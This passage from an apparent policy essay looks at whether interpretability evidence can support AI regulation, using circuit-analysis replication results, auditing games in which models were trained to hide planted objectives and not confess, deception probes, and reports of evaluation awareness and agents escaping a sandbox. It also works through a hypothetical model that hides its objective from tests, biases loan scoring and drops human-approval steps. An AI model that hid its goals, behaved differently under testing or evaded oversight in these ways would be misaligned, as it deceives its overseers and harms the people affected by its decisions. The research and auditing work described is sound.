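One of the scoring methods crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

A fixed program then translated every circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV. In the main version, each statement gives the part of the model where the behaviour mostly arises (early, middle or late layers) and classifies the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it includes. There are nine possible statements. Mahale wrote the program and the analysis plan before running the main experiment, and did not use a language model for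 the translation because variation in its output would have affected the result.

The flip rate, F, is the chance that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of specifications, n is the number that produced a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose ten analysts study one model, and five attribute the behaviour to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers. Then F = 1 − (5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1)/(10×9) = 1 − 28/90, or about 69%. The modal share (the share of the most common statement) is 50%.

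Mahale proposes that evidence is fit to file only if the modal share reaches a level set in advance, and considers levels of 80%, 90% and 95%. The 80% level still allows a fair amount of disagreement between pairs of analysts. If eight of the ten analysts agreed and the other two shared a different view, the evidence would pass, yet two analysts chosen at random would contradict each other 36% of the time.

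In the experiment, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, with a modal share of 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a sparse circuit in the late layers. An authority that received both filings could not treat them as descriptions of the same finding. Mahale also tried simpler statements meant for people affected by a decision, as Article 86 might require. The simplest had only two possible forms, and its modal share was 73%, but it still flipped in 39.5% of pairs.

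A standards body might try to solve the problem by prescribing one of the choices. The table shows what remained when Mahale compared only specifications that had something in common.

| What the specifications had in common | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Measure of whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
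| Circuit size, with statements that mention only the layers | 27.1% |
| Circuit size, for randomly drawn circuits | 42.3% |

Fixing the size of the circuit helped far more than fixing any of the seven choices. The circuits were also clearly more stable than random circuits of the same size, which shows that they contain real information. Without the control for size, the random circuits looked more stable, which Mahale attributes to very large random circuits that always produce the same statement.

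The median pair of circuits shared 4% of the connections that appeared in either one. This disagreement would matter less if the circuits performed the same computation in different ways, which they might still have done, so Mahale compared which sentences each circuit completed correctly. Two circuits were right on the same sentences hardly more often than expected by chance, given their overall accuracy.

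Circuit size makes the result harder to interpret. About a third of the specifications produced circuits with only ten connections, and the smallest circuits answered correctly only about half the time. A careful analyst might well reject such a circuit, so careful analysts would probably disagree less than the results across all specifications imply. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always led to the same statement, and by Mahale's counts they account for most of the 41.1% that agreed. Much of that agreement is therefore weak evidence about the model, since a circuit that includes nearly every component will be "distributed" whatever the model is doing.

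The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has planned but not yet run a repeat on a second small model, Pythia-160m, and writes that the effect of scale is untested. A frontier model has more components to disagree about, but researchers might also use better methods than the ones in this software. The experiment shows that a filing based on one circuit analysis should not count as reliable until somebody has measured how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, but it does not show that interpretability evidence about frontier models is unreliable.

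Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

### Looking for a planted objective

For many purposes, regulators may need to know only whether a model has a hidden objective, rather than have a full circuit. Researchers can use an auditing game to test whether such an objective can be found. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it.

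Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring system that rewarded it and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams investigating the model found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an ordinary interface failed.

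This is good evidence that deeper access can help investigators find a concealed aim, but weaker evidence that interpretability tools help. Seth and Sankarapu credit the successful teams' interpretability tools, but those teams could also search the training data, which may contain direct traces of the objective. Four teams and one model are too few to separate the two effects. The game also had a known right answer. An auditor of a real model does not know whether there is anything to find, so a failed search is much harder to interpret.

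AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the game many times. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, built 56 versions of an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, then trained it not to confess. The agent questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It did this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

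The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58%. It had a second AI system write many text fragments for the model to continue outside the usual chat format, and it did not use the model's internals. Tools that used activations did best on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker kind of training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse on average.

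Some of the models were biased against AI regulation, and the agent noticed this through conversation alone in only one of 16 runs. When it also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features people can label, it saw features about regulation and criticism of governments, asked about them, and succeeded in eight runs. But two of the tools that did not use the models' internals succeeded in 15. On another model, which cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about programming competitions, but the agent failed to work out what they meant.

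These results deserve some weight because Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability and had no obvious reason to want its tools to perform worse. Skilled people might still do better with the tools than these results suggest, since the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that often misused them. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, so aims that arise by accident in a real model could be harder to find with any method.

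Probes for deception look more promising. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 study in which probes caught 95–99% of a model's deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This would be impressive evidence in an audit of a few hundred answers, but in a deployed system that gives a million honest answers a day, it would mean 10,000 false alarms daily. Probes also learn from examples of lies, which may differ in kind from the lies that matter. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The first hidden layer they added made a large difference, and further layers added little. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, access to more of the model did not always help.

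Developers already use evidence from model internals to assess their own frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. It would be hard to tell from a transcript alone whether the model had this awareness or had simply made a mistake.

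Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts from the behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair because a regulator needs the size of the effect to decide how far to discount the good test results. Anthropic's suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to measuring that effect.

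### What a rule could require

A law could require developers to let outside investigators examine weights and activations without committing the state to any particular method. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reports that an outside regulator brought in after an incident typically sees only inputs, outputs and other external behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to internals as "currently highly limited" and notes that access in general depends on the developer's discretion. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that was not public.

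The main objection to giving auditors access to a model's internals is security. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), warn that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of a model, possibly including its weights. They suggest that evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers. Some audits don't need access to internals. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups, more queries and computing power improved the estimate more than access to internals did. But that access was decisive when they tried to detect whether a developer had swapped in a false answer. A law could therefore match access to the purpose of the audit and let companies offer more data or computing power instead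 where that works equally well.

Access alone also produces no findings, as AuditBench shows. But it still seems the easiest of these demands to justify now, because without it outsiders cannot use interpretability methods or find out how well they work on frontier models.

Legislators could require any company that relies on interpretability evidence to explain how it got that evidence. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes a suitable format for research papers. Researchers would say whether they are making a causal claim, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

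Such a rule would take little effort to follow and would expose a common weakness. If patching a certain direction in the activations changes a model's output as expected, that does not prove the direction carries the concept. Lin and Liu cite a study in which an unrelated direction produced the same change. They found no section stating such assumptions in any of the ten papers they examined closely, or in a wider sample of 30. The wider check used only abstracts and basic details, where a separate section would not be expected to appear, so the ten papers are the better evidence, though Lin and Liu did not choose them at random.

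The weakness of a reporting rule is that a company with no interpretability research would have nothing to report. The rule could even discourage this research if careful researchers had to disclose their doubts while their competitors didn't have to disclose anything. Amodei's proposal partly avoids this problem, because a company would have to disclose how it uses interpretability, and the public could see if it didn't use it at all.

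A stricter rule would accept evidence about a model's internals only if independent analysts reached the same conclusion. Under Mahale's protocol, the company would list the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, publish the program that turns results into statements, and report how many combinations of those choices produce the same statement. The regulator would not have to decide which choice is correct. This suits audits, because their findings are of little use if they change with the auditor.

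Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a company would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, and support it with a probe, a patching experiment, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would rerun all three in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, including any failure. The probe, for example, would have to rank a random positive example above a random negative one at least 95% of the time. Rerunning the company's own code would catch errors and invented results, but Mahale's protocol would also catch a result that depends on one convenient choice.

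Both would be difficult to impose on frontier models today. Mahale's evidence failed its own standard on a model that is tiny by current measures. Seth and Sankarapu think their probes and smaller patching experiments could work on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they call full patching under secure conditions "aspirational" for models above 405 billion, so they want the pilot to be voluntary. A company could also game Mahale's protocol by listing only choices that lead to the same result, so someone independent would have to approve the list. Analysts can also agree on a result that is empty or wrong, as happened with the very large circuits in the experiment.

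*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a full mechanistic understanding of agents on long tasks as far beyond current capabilities, but considers targeted work on safety-critical circuits feasible soon. A legal demand for full understanding would therefore be premature. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop guidelines on a public platform where anyone can post failed replications and criticism. They also say that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested it in practice.

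But the tests that regulators would rely on in the meantime may be getting weaker. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are declining, some faster than expected. METR found the limited capabilities of Anthropic's models reassuring, but those limits will not last either. If nobody outside the companies gains experience with internal evidence before then, regulators will have to learn to judge it when they most need it.

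Legislators who prefer to wait could at least decide what evidence would change their minds. Seth and Sankarapu do this for their own proposal, saying they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, existing evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives without looking inside models, or if pilots showed that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling an aligned model from one that hides its misalignment well.

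## What the documents share and where they differ

Laws, standards, purchasing rules and company policies on AI ask for very different things, but hardly any require developers to look for objectives they do not already suspect a model has. To compare them, suppose that a large American company releases a frontier model that passes all its tests. During training, the model acquired the unintended objective of making people depend more on AI. It acts on this objective rarely, and never when it recognises a test. When it scores loan applications for a bank, it marks down people whose work competes with AI, such as a self-employed translator, and gives low income as the reason. When it writes software, it sometimes leaves out a step where a person must approve the result.

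### One model in ten files

| Document | What would be on file | Could the file reveal the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO texts on explainability and transparency | Explanation methods the company chose; data, training and settings | Only if the company chose a method that examines internals, and the method worked |
| ETSI specification | Purpose, data sources, logged events | The log could show a pattern in the rejections, but not its cause |
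| AI Act, high-risk rules | Logs, instructions for use, technical documentation | A pattern, if someone compares applicants by profession while the logs still exist |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Architecture, size, training stages, training data | No |
| EU code, safety chapter | Test results, intended behaviour, reasons why the risk is acceptable | Possibly, if evaluators study activations or the model gives itself away in its chain of thought |
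| NIST framework and template | Which characteristics the company measured | No, though an honest entry would warn readers that nobody had checked |
| US purchasing rules | Use policy, model card, guides, results of government tests | Only if a government test provoked the behaviour |
| California's and New York's laws | Safety framework, transparency report, risk summaries | Not before the model deceives its developer outside a test and the developer notices |
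| Company risk reports | Alignment tests, safeguards, some interpretability findings | Possibly, if researchers look for the right thing |
| GDPR and American credit law | Actual reasons for a rejected loan | A bank that tested the reasons could find that profession mattered |

Credit law does better here than most of the rules written for frontier models. To check the stated reason, the bank could raise the translator's income in the application and run the model again. If the score stayed the same, income was probably not the reason. If the score rose when the bank changed only her profession, the bank would have found an undisclosed factor without access to the model's internals. But it would not have found the model's objective. Translators may well be losing work to AI, so the bank could reasonably conclude that the model had learned a real risk of default.

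The safety chapter of the EU code requires the developer to describe how it intends the model to behave, so a hidden objective would be a departure from that description. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests ways to find out whether a company left an intended behaviour out of its specification, such as reading its advertisements, safety framework and evaluations. This is a good way to catch a careless or evasive specification, but it wouldn't help with an objective the company never intended, because it wouldn't appear in any of those sources.

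Most of the remaining rows depend on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator audit models with planted behaviours, and the results varied greatly with the behaviour. In ordinary conversation, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When the researchers also gave it the results of an automated test suite with 106 fixed starting instructions, it found the deference in 41 runs but the concern for animals in only 37. The suite mostly covered scenarios such as high-stakes sabotage, and seems to have distracted the investigator from behaviour it would otherwise have noticed.

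The results also depended on how a model acquired its behaviour. The most successful tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. Its advantage largely disappeared in models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. A developer that doesn't know how an objective arose can't tell which of these cases its own model resembles.

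### How far each word moved

The next table sorts the main cases by what happened to each word. Some cases matter far more than others, so the number of entries in a column means little.

| Word | Requirement narrowed | Different meaning from the start | Demand kept or strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and explainability | ISO's 2025 definition accepts justifications; the AI Act leaves explainability in a recital; NIST's 2023 definitions omit an earlier accuracy principle | NIST's "interpretability"; the AI Act's duty to help deployers interpret an output | GDPR, as the EU's top court reads it; American credit notices; the European model clauses |
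| Transparency | ETSI's duties fall short of its definition; GSA's March draft accepted a system card | ISO/IEC 12792; the EU documentation form; OMB's minimum | GDPR, where an explanation must be intelligible; ISO's move from making information available to communicating it |
| Safety | California's "critical safety incident"; OpenAI's removal of persuasion; Anthropic's move from acceptable risk to a "strong argument" | NIST's "safe", which comes from engineering | The EU code's safety chapter; Google DeepMind's additions of deceptive alignment and manipulation |

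In most of these documents, "transparency" never meant insight into a model's computation, so compliance writers can hardly have taken the word from interpretability researchers. Critics are right that a model can be called transparent even if nobody understands how it computes its outputs. That makes the word misleading, but it doesn't show that its meaning has changed.

ISO and NIST both made small but important changes to how they define interpretability and explainability. Their earlier texts tied explanations to what actually produced the result, and their later definitions do so less clearly. For the imagined model, few requirements would be worse to lose. Under the later definitions, "Your income is too low" could be an acceptable justification for rejecting the translator, and it would help hide the model's objective.

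Of the three terms, safety changed the most in meaning, broadening in some ways and narrowing in others. Most of the changes concern which harms count and how sure a company has to be, rather than how to adapt a research idea for compliance. For example, a company that drops persuasion from its framework has decided to track fewer dangers, and it could reverse that decision without new research.

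### Why so little evidence concerns the model itself

Auditors need repeatable checks, which explains much of the paperwork. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) describes a trade-off familiar from legal theory: precise rules limit officials' discretion, but they also help companies that can predict the check to pass it without serving its purpose. A fixed test suite has the same weakness. Yet a repeatable check can also test whether a claim is true, as the bank's test of the translator's income does. The need for repeatability may explain why no rule requires a circuit analysis, but it doesn't explain why an ISO specification accepts reasons that played no part in a decision.

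Technology-neutral drafting explains even less, because lawmakers can require an accurate account without naming a technique. The official commentary on American credit notices, for example, lets lenders choose their method but requires the reasons they give to be accurate.

Companies care about trade secrets. xAI, which sued over California's training-data law, called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. But secrecy mainly affects who may read a file. In the transparency chapter of the code of practice, the European Commission (2025) reminds recipients of information from the documentation form that they must keep it confidential. The Commission could therefore have used the form to ask for more about a model's internals without making any of it public. In the imagined case,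 the company has no secret to protect, because it doesn't know about the objective. Secrecy does harm indirectly, by keeping out researchers who might have found the objective.

The effect of standards committees' membership is harder to judge. Industry influence is best documented where officials and legislators worked in public, as with GSA's contract clause. Campaigners allege that a few large companies dominate the European standards work, but outsiders have no minutes that would let them link particular wording to a company. ISO's refusal to count development documents as explainability suggests that vendors' convenience was not the only concern, since a committee that wanted only to make compliance easy for them would have had little reason to exclude those documents.

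The immaturity of interpretability methods is the explanation that best fits the cases. Where a small scoring model makes the decision, people can find out which factors counted, and the law requires them to. Nobody can do this reliably for a frontier model, and no binding rule requires it. But immature methods don't explain most of the changes to safety. For example, California could have required reports of near misses without any progress in interpretability.

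### Audits, symbols and the courts

Two accounts from the social sciences predict that compliance will become hollow, for different reasons. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that organisations reshape themselves so that auditors can check them, and that auditors then tend to examine the systems of control rather than the work itself. Applied to AI, this predicts that organisations will document their procedures at length but say little about their models. The proposed assessment scheme for the AI Act, which consists mostly of controls, closely matches this prediction.

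In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) takes up three criticisms of the theory: its focus on the United Kingdom, its lack of a mechanism to explain why the effects persist, and its tendency to "sample on the dependent variable", meaning to choose cases because they already show the effect. The last is also a serious risk with AI documents. Someone who studied only forms and checklists would find ritual everywhere and miss the European ruling against the Austrian credit agency.

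The sociologist Lauren Edelman was interested in what companies do to the law. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, set out to explain why so much inequality remained in American workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act. The answer was a process called legal endogeneity, in which the organisations that a law regulates end up shaping what it means. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, describes its stages:

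1. Legislators pass a law with vague terms, such as "discrimination", often alongside rules about process.
2. Lawyers and personnel staff inside companies interpret it mainly as a risk of lawsuits.
3. They create policies, training, complaint procedures and new offices, some of which have no power.
4. Managers apply the law through these structures, according to the company's priorities.
5. Companies use the structures against employees who complain, and many people come to see them as progress in themselves.
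6. Judges accept the structures as evidence that the company obeyed the law.

Two Supreme Court cases on sexual harassment show how the last stage can happen. In 1986, the court suggested that a good grievance procedure might help protect an employer from liability. In 1998, it turned this into a formal defence for employers that had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and whose employee had unreasonably failed to use their procedures.

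Waldman found a similar process in privacy law, using interviews with engineers, privacy staff and vendors' executives, product demonstrations, and industry literature. Vague rules were part of the problem, but so were clear procedural rules, which were easy to automate and produced paper trails that could then take the place of protection. Waldman also met many privacy professionals who worked hard for consumers, and thought in 2020 that the process was incomplete and that lawmakers could still reverse it.

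*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of people who work on AI ethics in companies, concludes that AI policy "is subject to legal endogeneity", meaning that companies help shape the rules that govern them. Safety frameworks are probably the best evidence, because companies invented them and California, New York and the EU code's drafters then made them a duty or a commitment. The texts have since partly merged. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written as if by an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU code but also on existing company policies and SB 53.

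The companies' practice came before the law, whereas in Edelman's theory it develops in response to the law. This makes the theory less dependent on courts. Under SB 53, companies don't need a lenient judge to defer to their own promises, because legislators have already made those promises the standard.

The evidence is mixed on whether officials defer to companies, as Edelman would expect. The city of Vienna did so when it refused to enforce the first ruling against the credit agency, but the EU's top court then set a standard that the agency could not meet with a vague statement. In California, the Attorney General has used OpenAI's internal policies as evidence against the company.

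Some dispute that corporate procedures do so much damage. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman, argues that managers' versions of the law are not always detrimental. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) quotes a privacy lawyer who called it "a false conclusion" that privacy assessments don't work. Waldman's evidence shows that hollow compliance exists but cannot show how common it is, so both replies are consistent with it.

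Kimberly Krawiec, reviewing Edelman's book, picks out three conditions in it that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. Rules on frontier models meet all three. Credit law has clearer outcome measures, because an examiner can show that a lender's stated reason is false. That may be why credit law has remained stricter, and it suggests that a measurable outcome preserves a word's meaning better than a strict definition does.

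### The renamed safety institutes

Politicians can change the terms used in AI policy without involving auditors. On 14 February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, called the renaming a significant change in the country's approach.

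The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle and Hogarth. In a letter to Parliament ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. The institute has since tested whether frontier models recognise evaluations and whether people can still monitor them, both questions from alignment research. It dropped "safety" from its name but kept working on much of the subject. The government used "security" to mean protecting the country from crime, weapons and hostile states, whereas Khlaaf uses it to mean protecting AI systems.

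The American change went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a statement that instead describes the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

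The new priorities seem to matter for the imagined model. The statement lists backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" among the things to look for in adversaries' AI systems. For American systems, it refers more generally to vulnerabilities and threats, and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. A hidden objective in an American model could still come up under such an agreement, but it would not be a demonstrable risk until somebody found it.

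Other bodies later dropped "safety" from their names too. In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In May 2026, NIST removed "Safety" from the name of a consortium that had begun with more than 280 organisations, though it also restarted the group's work on chemical and biological security. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST.

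Compliance does not explain these changes, because the institutes do not certify companies and nobody needed a definition of "safety" that an auditor could check. The names and the work did not change to the same extent. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes the renamed network as still considering that trust depends on "a shared understanding of why AI systems behave as they do". This view is closer to the aims of interpretability research than most of the binding rules are.

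### Changes in public and behind closed doors

Some of these meanings changed publicly. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after a long public fight, and anyone can compare the bill with SB 53. GSA asked for comments twice. Press releases announced the institutes' new names. Anthropic and OpenAI published their new frameworks and gave reasons for most of the changes.

Some changes were visible but hard to follow. Negotiators dropped Parliament's stronger version of Article 13 of the AI Act, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on credit algorithms in a notice that covered dozens of other documents.

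The standards bodies made their changes much more quietly. No public record explains why ISO's definitions lack the words "correctly" and "faithful" from the workshop proposals. Some of the most relevant clauses are behind a paywall, and the European committee's minutes are still not public. None of this proves that anyone weakened the texts on purpose, and the known changes are modest.

### What records can do after an incident

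The case for documentation is strong even though it will rarely reveal a model's hidden objective, because records let people without special knowledge of neural networks hold a company to account. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that versioning, change-logs and release discipline set expectations and make later review possible, even though they don't make the models less opaque.

Two events in 2026 support this. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The group could make the accusation because the company had to publish its commitments and follow them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, fifteen Republican state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, formally demanded that the company preserve the evidence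 (Park, 2026, *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*). California's investigation later revealed how often the company had lost control of its agents. Without records, investigators would have had to rely on what employees remembered.

Records may also become more useful as research improves. A new interpretability method might find the imagined model's objective in 2029, and investigators could then use old logs to work out which loans and software it had affected. They would also need the model's weights, and companies may have deleted the logs years earlier.

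The best reply is that a complete and honest file can still mislead, because its writers did not know about the objective. Every test result for the imagined model would be genuine, but a regulator who read the file might well feel more confident than one who had read nothing, and that extra confidence would be mistaken. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* itself warns of "publication without constraint", in which companies win deference with policies and review boards that change little in practice.

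Keeping a record also doesn't ensure that anybody sees it, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* shows for the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence that records help comes mostly from investigations that began after something had gone wrong. Investigating afterwards may be enough for the translator, because the bank can reconsider her application. But if the model has spent two years removing human approval from the software that runs a power grid, the first incident may be irreversible.
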